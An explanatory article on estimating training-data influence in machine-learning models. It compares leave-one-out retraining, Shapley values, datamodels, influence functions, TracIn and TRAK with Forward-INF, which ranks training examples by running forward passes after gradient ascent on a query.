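# Estimating the influence of training data with forward passes instead of gradients

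## What is the influence of a training example, and why is it costly to estimate?

Training data attribution scores each example in a machine-learning model's training set by its influence on a particular prediction. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace the idea to early statistical work on linear regression, where a single outlier can move the fitted line almost anywhere and statisticians wanted to identify such points. Researchers now use it to find mislabelled or deliberately poisoned examples, debug models, choose training data and decide what a contributor's data is worth.

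Most estimators in use compute a gradient for every training example. Computing a gradient takes more time and memory than making a prediction, and it requires access to the model's weights. Newer methods replace some or all of these gradients with forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, Forward-INF. How much time and memory this saves depends on what the older methods compute and on what influence means.

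### A counterfactual about training

Suppose someone trains a model on a set of examples D. Call one of those examples z, and call the test example or model output whose causes are under investigation the query, q. The influence of z on q is the change in the model's loss on q that comes from including z in training, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Ko and colleagues write it as a difference between two models:

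influence of z on q = (loss on q after training on D) − (loss on q after training on D without z)

Suppose a classifier mistakes a query photograph of a deer for a horse, with a loss of 2.3, and its training set includes another photograph of a deer wrongly labelled "horse". If deleting the mislabelled photograph and retraining lowers the loss on the query to 0.4, that photograph has an influence of +1.9 on the query. Positive values here mean the example is harmful, and negative values mean it is helpful. Many papers use the opposite sign, so anyone comparing scores from two methods has to check which convention each uses.

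A training example's influence depends as much on the whole training set-up as on the example itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed can change it.

### Passes, gradients and curvature

A neural network passes an input through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies and adds using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Image classifiers commonly have millions of parameters, and large language models have billions. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers to compute the output and its loss.

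The backward pass starts from that loss and uses the chain rule of calculus to work back through the layers and find how the loss would change if each parameter rose very slightly. The gradient is the resulting list, with one number per parameter. In its simplest form, training repeatedly computes a gradient and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

Gradients also show how a training step on one example affects the loss on another. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1) on z and (3, 1) on q. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives a product of 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. A training step on z with a step size of 0.01 then lowers the loss on q by about 0.05, because the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If the product were negative, the step on z would raise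 the loss on q. Every gradient method described below uses some version of this product.

A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one setting of the parameters, and the slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian is the matrix of those changes for every pair of parameters, and it describes how sharply the training loss curves around that setting. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, which is a trillion entries for a model with one million parameters.

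### Estimating influence by training again

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's influence directly by deleting the example, training again from the start, and comparing the results. Scoring every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, would require training 50,000 extra models, one for each image. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) still treat leave-one-out retraining as the rigorous check on an attribution method. They note that it takes so much computation that work on language models has moved towards indirect tests, such as whether the selected data improves performance on some task. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that, for neural networks with several layers, finding the exact effect of one training example can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no efficient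 general algorithm is known.

Besides requiring a lot of computation, leave-one-out can miss the influence of duplicates. If a training set contains two copies of the same photograph, deleting only one barely changes the model's prediction, so each copy gets a score near zero even when the two together determine that prediction.

Shapley values fix this problem. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the training examples as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the trained model's performance. An example's Shapley value is the change in performance from adding it, averaged over every order in which the training examples could be added. Suppose a model scores 10 points with either or both copies of the photograph and 0 with neither. Whichever copy is added first contributes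 10 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 5, whereas leave-one-out gives each of them 0. *Data Shapley* (2019), which proposed the method for machine learning, sets out fairness conditions that leave-one-out violates and proves that any valuation meeting them must take the Shapley form. Computing the values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the training set, and even twenty examples have more than a million subsets. Practical versions sample the subsets but still train thousands of models.

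The datamodels method also trains models on many random subsets of the training set. It records each model's output on the query, then fits a linear regression that predicts this output from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were in the subset. The coefficient on an example is its score. Somewhat surprisingly, a linear rule works well even for deep networks. On CIFAR-10, *Datamodels* (2022) reports a near-perfect match between the predictions and the average outputs of models trained on subsets that were not used to fit the regression.

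*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats datamodels as a kind of oracle, which gives very good answers but needs more computation than most people have available. According to the paper, an accurate fit takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining with a tool from robust statistics. They do not delete z. They ask how the trained parameters would shift if z counted very slightly more in the training loss, a question that calculus can answer in closed form provided the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training has reached the bottom. With n training examples, including z amounts to giving it an extra weight of 1/n. The chain rule then carries the shift in parameters over to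 the loss on the query:

influence of z on q ≈ −(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which gives the direction and strength of z's push on the parameters. Badly fitted examples tend to have large gradients, so outliers can dominate. ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the query, which shows which parameter changes matter to that prediction. H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, accounts for how the other training examples constrain the parameters. The same push moves the parameters much less in a direction that many examples constrain, where the curvature is high, than in a direction that few constrain. The minus sign makes the influence negative, which means helpful, when the two gradients agree after this correction.

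The inverse Hessian matters because it can change whether a training example appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and measured the influence of each training example on one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful. When it was included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

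Koh and Liang also compared the estimates with real retraining. For a misclassified digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained a linear classifier without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Deep networks are harder because their loss is not convex and training usually stops short of a minimum. Koh and Liang argued that the estimates are still useful for these networks. But when Park and colleagues ran tests on standard image and language tasks, influence functions predicted the behaviour of retrained networks much less well than their own method did.

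TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does away with the Hessian by following the course of training. In its ideal form the method watches the loss on the query at every training step and credits each drop or rise to the example in use at that step. The credits of all the examples then add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Since nobody knows the queries in advance, the practical version works from checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training:

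TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(q; θₜ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints θₜ, and ηₜ is the step size at each one. Each term is the two-list product from the toy example, and a positive score means that z lowered the loss on q. Two copies of the same photograph each get credit, because the score measures what each example did during training rather than what would have happened without it.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by corrupting labels. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images the wrong label that a trained model found most plausible, trained a network on the result, and ranked the images by their influence on themselves. They expected mislabelled images to rank high because the rest of the data gives them little support. More than 80% of the corrupted images fell in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and for a third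 method. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the gradients of the network's last layer for both TracIn and influence functions. A method can also do well on this test by spotting unusual images, so a good result does not show that it measures the effect of removing them.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, tries to get the accuracy of datamodels from a handful of trained models. It starts by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. In that approximation the network behaves like a logistic regression, an old and well-understood statistical model, whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output on each example. Those inputs are enormous, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix that squeezes millions of numbers down to a few thousand or fewer; a classical theorem guarantees that products between the shortened lists stay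 close to the originals with high probability. A known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression then supplies the scores:

scores for q = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

φ(q) is the query's shortened gradient and Φ is the stack of shortened training gradients. The matrix ΦᵀΦ does the job that the Hessian does in an influence function, at a size that a computer can invert. Q gives more weight to examples that the model still gets wrong. Finally TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero. On CIFAR-10 and on a question-answering task, Park and colleagues found it as effective as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster. It still needs a gradient for every training example, from every one of the models.

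### Scoring the scores

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which most later work uses to make that comparison. It is the rank correlation between the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data and the outputs predicted by summing the influence scores of the examples in each subset.

A hypothetical training set has four examples, and a method scores their influence on the query's loss as −0.5 for a, −0.2 for b, +0.3 for c and 0 for d. Someone picks three subsets and, for each one, adds up the scores, trains a model on it and measures the model's loss on the query. The table shows two possible results of the retraining.

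| Subset | Sum of scores | Loss after retraining, case 1 | Loss after retraining, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| a, c | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| c, d | +0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **LDS** | | **1.0** | **0.5** |

In case 1 the losses come out in the predicted order, so the LDS is 1. In case 2 the first two subsets swap places, and the LDS falls to 0.5. A complete reversal would give −1, and scores unrelated to the model would give about 0 on average. The LDS depends only on the order, so a method can get the size of every effect wrong and still have an LDS of 1.

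Real evaluations use many more subsets. Park and colleagues drew 100, each with half of the training data, trained five models on each to average out the randomness of training, and repeated the comparison for 2,000 queries. Five hundred training runs are feasible for a small network but not for a large language model, which is why published LDS figures are mostly for small models. Removing half of the data is also a much larger change than removing one example, so a good LDS is more direct evidence about which groups of examples matter than about the influence of any single example.

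*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares current methods on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. EK-FAC, an influence function with a detailed approximation of the Hessian, scored highest at 0.39. LoGRA, a projection method that shortens gradients much as TRAK does, scored 0.31. A plain product of gradients at the final checkpoint, shortened to the same size but without the Hessian correction, scored 0.06.

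### Where the cost comes from

Ko and colleagues compared computing gradients with inference, a forward pass alone, on ViT-B/32, a widely used image-recognition network. Computing gradients took up to 10.92 times as long and used 5.36 times the memory.

Extra computation explains part of the difference in time. A typical layer needs one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass and up to two in the backward pass, so a gradient should take about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. A ratio near eleven suggests that something else is also slowing the gradients down, most likely the loss of batching.

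Graphics processors are fast because they handle many examples at once. A forward pass over a batch of 32 images returns 32 separate losses. A backward pass over the same batch ordinarily returns only the average of the 32 gradients, which is all that training requires. Attribution requires the individual gradients, which can't be recovered from the average. A crude way to get them is to process the examples one at a time, but this leaves most of the processor idle.

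Computing a gradient also takes more memory than running a forward pass alone. During a forward pass, the computer can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs those results again, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory, along with a gradient as large as the model.

The Hessian adds computation too, though less than its size suggests. The number of operations needed to form and invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided this by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient without forming the matrix. The same product can be used for the whole training set, but it must still be multiplied by the gradient of each training example, which takes millions of backward passes for a corpus of millions of documents.

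An investigator with many queries can either repeat those passes each time or save the gradients to disk. The gradients of a large model are too large to save in full. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes, and a million of them would take 28 petabytes. Even shortened gradients take a lot of space. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, LoGRA's files took 575 GiB for GPT2-small, more than a thousand times the size of the model, and 1,639 GiB for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B. Scoring a batch of queries on GPT2-small took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent reading gradients from disk. EK-FAC stored only 2.1 GiB because it recomputed the training gradients, but it needed 20 hours for its batch. Shortening the gradients further saves space but reduces accuracy. Cutting LoGRA's files to a sixteenth of their size lowered its LDS from 0.31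 to 0.14.

### How far software has closed the gap

Work in 2026 has reduced the storage that gradients need. Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, compresses each stored gradient into a pair of short lists whose product approximates the original. On OLMo-3-7B, it used a twentieth of LoGRA's storage and scored about a tenth lower on a test of whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples makes the query's output more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a loss of safety back to training data, adopts the same compression and stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024. It still describes computing and storing a full gradient for every document as infeasible at the scale of large language models. LoRIF also has to compute every training gradient once before compressing it, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

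*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that makes the computation itself more efficient. The gradient for one layer is the product of two smaller matrices, one holding the layer's inputs and the other the signals that come back during the backward pass. Keeping these two factors is exact and often more efficient than multiplying them out. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 16.8 million entries, while the factors for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) have 4.2 million. At 2,048 tokens, the factors have as many entries as the full gradient. The library estimates which method is more efficient for each layer and operation, and uses that one. It also collects the separate gradients of a whole batch in a single backward pass, which solves much of the batching problem.

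On four H200 processors, with models from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues report an average of 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library. The competing libraries also compute gradients, so this figure doesn't measure how much slower a gradient now is than a forward pass. A gradient needs extra matrix multiplications that better software cannot remove, and these alone make it take two or three times as long as a forward pass. A cautious reading is that the gap has narrowed from around ten times towards that minimum.

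A developer who plans ahead can collect gradients with less extra computation. Training already performs backward passes, and dattri-LLM can record each example's gradient during them. When these gradients were used to discard unhelpful examples during fine-tuning, recording them added almost no overhead. An auditor who starts after training has finished has to run separate backward passes to get the gradients.

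### Two meanings of "black box"

Papers on attribution often describe models as "black-box", which can mean two different things. Koh and Liang use the phrase in their title for a model whose predictions are hard to explain. Such a model is opaque even to someone who has all its weights. Their method needs gradients and products with the Hessian, so it requires full access to the model. In security research and auditing, the phrase usually means a model that outsiders can query but whose owner withholds the weights and gradients. "Limited-access" is a clearer name for that case, and the degree of access varies, since some owners let customers fine-tune a model through a service.

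A method can reduce the computation needed without reducing the access it requires, or the reverse. Forward-INF cuts the number of gradients from one per training example to a few for the query. Ko and colleagues present it as an answer to the growth of "large-scale black-box models", but it still updates the model's parameters and so requires the weights. Datamodels use no gradients and only need the model's outputs, but they require the training data and the means to train the model thousands of times. An outsider who has neither can train or obtain a proxy model to use in place of the model under study, but must then argue that the two respond to data in the same way.

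A laboratory that has a model's weights and ten million documents to rank is limited by computation, so it would benefit from faster gradients or from replacing them with forward passes. A novelist who suspects that a commercial chatbot learned from her books has no access to the model's weights. She cannot compute any gradients, so a faster way to compute them would not help her.

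## How can a forward pass stand in for a gradient on each training example?

An investigator usually has one or a few queries and a training set of thousands to billions of examples. Gradient methods run a backward pass for every training example, while Forward-INF runs backward passes only on the query. It uses the query to alter the model slightly, then runs forward passes on the training examples to see which losses have changed.

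*Forward-INF*, a 2023 workshop paper, presented an early version of the method. Its abstract describes a "dual problem" in which the query and the training example trade places, and treats this problem as equivalent to the original. The full paper, which Ko and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, calls this idea the mirrored influence hypothesis, but its formal statement claims only that the two kinds of influence are correlated.

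### The two questions

Train-to-test influence is the quantity that attribution normally seeks, and it concerns what happens to the query when a training example z leaves the training set. Test-to-train influence concerns what happens to z when the query joins the training set. In the notation used so far:

train-to-test influence = (loss on q after training on D) − (loss on q after training on D without z)

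test-to-train influence = (loss on z after training on D and q) − (loss on z after training on D)

Each formula subtracts the loss of the model trained on less data from the loss of the model trained on more, so the signs agree. A negative value means that one example helps the model with the other, and a positive value means that the two conflict.

In the deer example, the classifier mistakes the query photograph for a horse because another deer in the training set is wrongly labelled "horse". The classifier has learned that wrong label, so its loss on the mislabelled photograph is low, say 0.2. Adding the query to the training set with its correct label, "deer", might raise that loss to 0.9, which gives a test-to-train influence of +0.7. The train-to-test influence was +1.9, so both are positive, indicating a conflict between the two photographs, but they differ in size. This difference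 doesn't matter for ranking training examples as long as both measures put them in the same order.

The second formula, taken literally, still requires retraining the model, though only once per query instead of once per training example. Forward-INF replaces that retraining with a short update to the existing model.

### The algorithm

Ko and colleagues start from a trained model, a query and the training set. The user chooses a number of steps K and a step size α.

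1. Run every training example through the trained model and record its loss.
2. Copy the model and compute the gradient of the copy's loss on the query. Move the copy's parameters by α times that gradient, which makes the loss on the query go up. Do this K times, with a fresh gradient each time.
3. Run every training example through the altered copy and record its loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, and rank the training examples by the rise.

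Step 2 uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on the query, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent to lower the loss. Researchers often call this unlearning, because it makes the model worse at a chosen example. If the model relies on similar features to handle the query and a training example, the loss on that training example rises too.

Ascent reverses the sign of the score. A training example that helps with the query has a negative influence under both formulas above, but its loss rises when the model unlearns the query, so its Forward-INF score is positive. An appendix to the paper divides the score by a small negative weight, which restores the original sign, but the published algorithm does not. The ranking is otherwise unchanged, but anyone who reads it from the wrong end will mistake the most helpful examples for the most harmful.

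The size of a score also depends on K and α. Doubling the step size roughly doubles every score when the steps are small. The scores can therefore rank training examples, but they do not predict how much deleting one would change the loss on the query.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of its loss on the query is (1, 1). One ascent step with α = 0.01 raises each parameter by 0.01. The table shows how this step changes the loss on each of three training examples.

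| Training example | Gradient of its loss | Change in its loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.01 = +0.010 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | 0 × 0.01 + 1.5 × 0.01 = +0.015 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.01 = −0.010 |

B ranks first and A second. C ranks last because unlearning the query improves the model's prediction on C, which means the query and C conflict.

The table lists the training gradients only to explain the result. Forward-INF never computes them. It would run B through the model before and after the step and find, for example, a loss of 0.700 and then 0.715. The difference, 0.015, is the product of the two gradients, 1.5, multiplied by the step size. In general, for a small step:

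(loss on z after the step) − (loss on z before the step) ≈ α ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

The gradient of the loss on a training example z gives the slope in every direction the parameters could move, but its product with the query's gradient depends only on the slope in the direction of the query's gradient. Two forward passes are enough to estimate that slope, by measuring the loss on z before and after a small move in that direction. For a model with a billion parameters, Forward-INF can therefore estimate the one number used for ranking without computing the billion entries of the gradient on z.

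The right-hand side is also one term of the TracIn sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, derives TracIn by applying the same approximation to the effect that a training step on z has on the query. Unlearning in several steps resembles TracIn more closely, because the total change in loss is then approximately a sum of gradient products, one for each step. Isonuma and Titov (2024) show this in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, which uses the same swap to score whole datasets. The products in this sum come from the steps of unlearning the query, whereas TracIn's come from checkpoints of the model's original training.

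### What the short update leaves out

Ko and colleagues justify the update with a short derivation. Adding the query to the training set with a small weight ε adds ε times the query's loss to the training objective. If training has reached a minimum, the old loss is flat at the current parameters. Close to that point, the new objective's slope comes only from the query, so the parameters should move along the query's gradient. The argument requires a large training set and a retrained model that is close to the original.

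The derivation ignores the curvature of the old loss, which influence functions account for with the inverse Hessian. Full retraining would move the parameters less in the directions that the other training examples constrain most, but a plain ascent step doesn't adjust for this.

Curvature can change the ranking in the two-parameter example. Suppose the rest of the training data constrains the second parameter four times as tightly as the first. Correcting for this shrinks the move in the second parameter from 0.01 to 0.0025. A's loss still rises by 0.010, but B's now rises by 0.00375, so A ranks first.

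The effect of leaving out the Hessian correction depends on the model. In Li and colleagues' comparison on GPT2-small, the plain gradient product scored far lower than EK-FAC, which includes the correction. The comparison is not exact because the plain product used shortened gradients. Still, a single very small ascent step should rank examples much as a plain product does.

Isonuma and Titov point out that a single unlearning step can restore the curvature if it uses Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian. The step then gives the influence function instead of the plain product of gradients. Only the query's gradient needs this correction, so the training examples still need only forward passes.

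Ko and colleagues also tested the short update against real retraining. They divided a small set of training images into groups with different shares of wrong labels and trained a small convolutional image classifier. They measured how much the loss on each group changed after retraining with a set of query images added, and how much it changed after two ascent steps on those query images instead. On CIFAR-10, the linear correlation between the two changes was 0.91 with 50 query images and 0.99 with 500. This is good evidence for the shortcut in that setting, but weaker evidence for the case of one query and one training example, because groups with very different numbers of wrong labels are much easier to tell apart than individual images.

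### Why ascent works better than it might seem

Ascent works here even though the second formula describes training on the query, which means descent. To a first approximation, a small step up changes each training example's loss by the same amount as a small step down, but with the opposite sign, so reversing the order of the list gives the same ranking.

Gradient descent and ascent on the query give different results once the model takes several steps, or when the changes in loss are too small to measure well. Ko and colleagues explain that a query resembling the training data usually has a small gradient, because the model already fits it. Descent improves the fit, so the gradient shrinks further and the training losses hardly change, whereas ascent worsens the fit and makes the gradient grow.

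For example, in a classifier with two classes, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the score for the right answer is one minus the probability of that answer. At a probability of 98%, the slope is 0.02. It falls to 0.01 if descent raises the probability to 99%, but rises to 0.5, 25 times its starting value, if ascent lowers the probability to 50%. Larger changes in the training losses are easier to compare and less likely to disappear in rounding errors.

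Ko and colleagues state, without giving numbers, that ascent and descent performed similarly well in their experiments. Later results for language models show a wide gap. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and used 25 short texts it generated as queries. For each query, they trained the model for one step on the three top-ranked training texts and measured how much the query's probability changed in either direction. The average change was 22.5% when the texts were ranked using descent and 83.4% when they were ranked using ascent. Ranking by the difference in loss between the model after ascent and the model after descent gave 101.2%, while three random training texts gave 4.3%.

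Descent therefore carries some information about influence, but it was a poor substitute for ascent in this test. Berdoz and colleagues rescaled each gradient before taking a step, so their figures do not directly contradict the claim about plain ascent and descent, but they are a reason not to assume that the choice is harmless.

### Choosing the number of steps

The changes in loss are hard to measure if the update is too small, and the gradient product no longer approximates them if the update is too large. In the two-parameter example, suppose the loss on A curves upwards as the first parameter rises, with a second derivative of 20, while the loss on B rises in a straight line. After a step of 0.01, A's loss has risen by 0.011, of which only 0.001 comes from the curvature, and B's has risen by 0.015, so B still ranks higher. After a step of 0.1, A's loss has risen by 0.20 and B's by 0.15,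 so A ranks higher.

A large update can also damage the model's performance beyond the query. Losses then rise on unrelated training examples, and the highest scores may go to the examples the model forgets most easily. Ko and colleagues suggest that protecting against this forgetting would likely improve the method. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) adds such protection for image generators by continuing to train the model on the training set while it unlearns the query.

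Very small updates have their own weakness, which is that they can rank other training examples above an exact duplicate of the query. In the two-parameter example, a duplicate has the same gradient as the query, (1, 1), and its loss rises by 0.020 after one step. The loss of an unusual training example with a gradient of (5, 0) rises by 0.050, so it ranks above the duplicate. TracIn often misses duplicates, and Ko and colleagues' explanation is that other training examples can have much longer gradients that point in a similar direction.

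Further ascent steps probably help because the duplicate's gradient grows together with the query's, while the unusual example's gradient need not grow. Ko and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations of its training images and found that a duplicate began to move away from the other images of its class after a few steps. If this explanation is right, some of the method's success comes from updates too large for the simple gradient product to describe.

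The best K and α therefore depend on the model. Ko and colleagues tune them by using some training examples as queries. The most influential training example for such a query should be its own copy in the training set, so they adjust K and α until those copies rank first. They settled on two steps of size 0.01 for the small convolutional network and three steps of size 0.00001 for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

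With a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, tuning this way needed only 25 examples to find settings that ranked the correct duplicate first every time. This result does not show how much the scores would change with a different K. Settings that find exact copies may also be wrong for finding a training example that influenced the query without resembling it.

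Isonuma and Titov found their version of the swap relatively sensitive to the step size and the number of steps. Their derivation favours few steps and large batches, so they used five steps over a single batch containing all the test examples. They note that true influence scores are usually unavailable for tuning, so they chose their settings on one test dataset and kept them for the rest.

### What each query costs

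Most of the computation in Forward-INF is forward passes over the training set. The query needs only K gradients, one for each step. Ko and colleagues measured a gradient as 10.92 times as much work as a forward pass, so three steps take about as much work as 33 forward passes. A training set like CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 forward passes for each model. Forward passes also avoid the batching problem that slows gradients down.

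One pass through the original model is enough for all queries, because its losses stay the same. Storing them takes one number per training example, or about four megabytes for a million examples, far less than storing gradients. Each query produces a different altered copy of the model, which needs its own pass over the training examples.

Gradient methods, by contrast, need a pass over the training set that takes a lot of compute, but a training gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass is enough for all queries. The investigator can save the gradients or, if all the queries are already available, use each gradient on every query before discarding it.

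The table gives the total compute, calculated rather than measured, in forward passes per training example. It excludes storage, the time to read gradients from disk, and the compute needed to multiply gradients together. The last column uses a ratio of three, which is roughly what the extra matrix multiplications in a backward pass require.

| Separate queries | Forward-INF | Reusable gradients, ratio 10.92 | Reusable gradients, ratio 3 |
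|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10.92 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 10.92 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 10.92 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 10.92 | 3 |
| 100 | 101 | 10.92 | 3 |

At the measured ratio of 10.92, Forward-INF loses its advantage after roughly ten separate queries. If more efficient software lowered the ratio to three, Forward-INF would have no advantage by the second query. Ko and colleagues measured 10.92 on one image-recognition network, and it was the highest ratio they found there, so the advantage could end at a different point for other models. In practice, the time and space needed to store and read gradients favour Forward-INF, sometimes strongly.

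An investigator can also query many test examples at once by taking the ascent steps on their average loss, which requires only one altered copy of the model. This suits a search for training data that harms performance on a small, clean reference set, which Ko and colleagues describe as usually less than 1% of the size of the training set. Each training example gets a single score for all the test examples together, so the investigator can't tell which test example was responsible.

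Even one query takes a lot of computation for a very large model. A training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so running the whole training set through the altered copy takes about a third as much as one round of training. The first query also needs a pass through the original model. For a language model that saw most of its data only once, the first query would therefore take around two thirds as much computation as training did, and each later query around a third. Computing a gradient for every example would take about as much as training. Neither method is practical for routine use, so investigators first narrow the search. Ko and colleagues scored candidate sets of at most 20,000 images, while Stable Diffusion's training data included a collection of about two billion.

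### What access the method needs

To run Forward-INF, an investigator needs the model's weights to compute gradients on the query, change a copy of the model and run forward passes on that copy. The investigator also needs the training examples, or at least a set of candidates to score. An outsider with limited access to the model cannot carry out the ascent steps.

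## Is influence the same in both directions?

Forward-INF estimates test-to-train influence, but an investigator wants train-to-test influence, so the method's ranking is useful only if the two agree. According to the mirrored influence hypothesis, they agree at least roughly across training examples or groups of them. Ko and colleagues support this with short proofs for two standard estimators and with retraining experiments.

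### Why the formulas are symmetric

Koh and Liang derived the influence-function estimate by giving the training example z an extra weight of 1/n in the training loss:

train-to-test influence ≈ −(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Ko and colleagues repeat the argument with the roles swapped. They add the query to the training loss with weight 1/n and follow the effect on z:

test-to-train influence ≈ −(1/n) · ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

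The two expressions are equal because the Hessian is symmetric. Its entry for parameters 1 and 2 is the rate at which the slope in parameter 1 changes as parameter 2 moves, and for a smooth loss this equals the rate at which the slope in parameter 2 changes as parameter 1 moves. The inverse of a symmetric matrix is also symmetric, so swapping the gradients leaves the product unchanged. For example, if H⁻¹ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the product is 3 in either order.

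The proof of symmetry is even shorter for TracIn, because its score is a sum of dot products of gradients, which stay the same when the two examples are swapped. But the model trained only on z, not on q. The score for z's influence on q therefore approximates something that happened during training, while the reverse score describes hypothetical steps on q at each saved checkpoint. A training run that included q would have passed through different checkpoints.

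### Where exact symmetry ends

Both proofs concern approximations to influence, and the true influences in the two directions can differ. For example, suppose the model is a single number, training sets it to the average of n measurements, and the loss on a measurement is half its squared distance from that number. The current average is 0, the training example z is a measurement of 3, and the query q is a measurement of 2.

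| Measurements in the training set | Influence-function estimate | True train-to-test influence | True test-to-train influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.060 | −0.061 | −0.059 |
| 5 | −1.20 | −1.78 | −0.94 |

The two directions nearly match with 100 measurements, but with five, one is almost twice the other, because removing one of five measurements changes the average a lot. The symmetry therefore holds best when a single example is a tiny share of the training set, and less well when an experimenter removes whole groups of examples.

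If an ideal Bayesian learner, which updates its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule, has seen neither z nor q, then learning z changes the probability of q by the same factor as learning q changes the probability of z. This symmetry holds for changes of any size. Suppose learning z would raise the probability of q from 0.50 to 0.75. Learning q would then raise the probability of z by the same factor of 1.5, for example from 0.20 to 0.30. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it falls by 0.41 in both cases. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) uses this symmetry to choose which examples a model should train on next.

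This version must start from a model that has not yet learned z, whereas Forward-INF starts from one that has. If the model has memorised z, its loss on z is already close to zero, so training on the query can barely lower it. Neural networks are also not exact Bayesian learners, and Mindermann and colleagues list their own use of ordinary training as an approximation.

One experiment comes close to the Bayesian starting point. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) describes a small image classifier trained on pictures of clothing and then fine-tuned on a single handwritten digit, which was new to it. The researchers measured how this changed its predictions on other digits, repeated the test for many pairs, and found that the effects were largely symmetric. For instance, learning a 2 affected the model's predictions on a 9 about as much as the reverse.

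### Retraining in both directions

Ko and colleagues tested the hypothesis by retraining models to measure both kinds of influence. They started with logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point, and a training procedure with no randomness, so that any difference between two models came from the data. For each of the ten test examples with the highest loss, they measured influence to and from individual training examples and computed the correlation between the two directions. They then averaged the ten correlations.

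Neural networks need a different design because their training is random. Two runs on the same data start from different parameters or see the examples in a different order, so they end with different losses. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much this randomness obscures the effect of one example. They trained small convolutional networks with and without each training image, using ten random starting points and five late checkpoints from each run. They then tested whether the average influence of each training image on each test image differed from zero. On a 500-image sample of CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69, far above the 0.05 below which scientists usually treat an effect as real. For a typical pair of images, the influence was therefore indistinguishable from noise. Pairs with a consistent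 influence were rare.

Ko and colleagues therefore used groups of images for their neural network. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones, and they trained it on 1,050 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing), or 900 from CIFAR-10. They gave half of the training images wrong labels and divided the images into 30 groups, with the share of wrong labels rising evenly from 0% in the first group to 100% in the last. All the test images had correct labels. For each group, they measured how removing it from the training set changed the loss on the test images, and how adding the test images changed the loss on the group.

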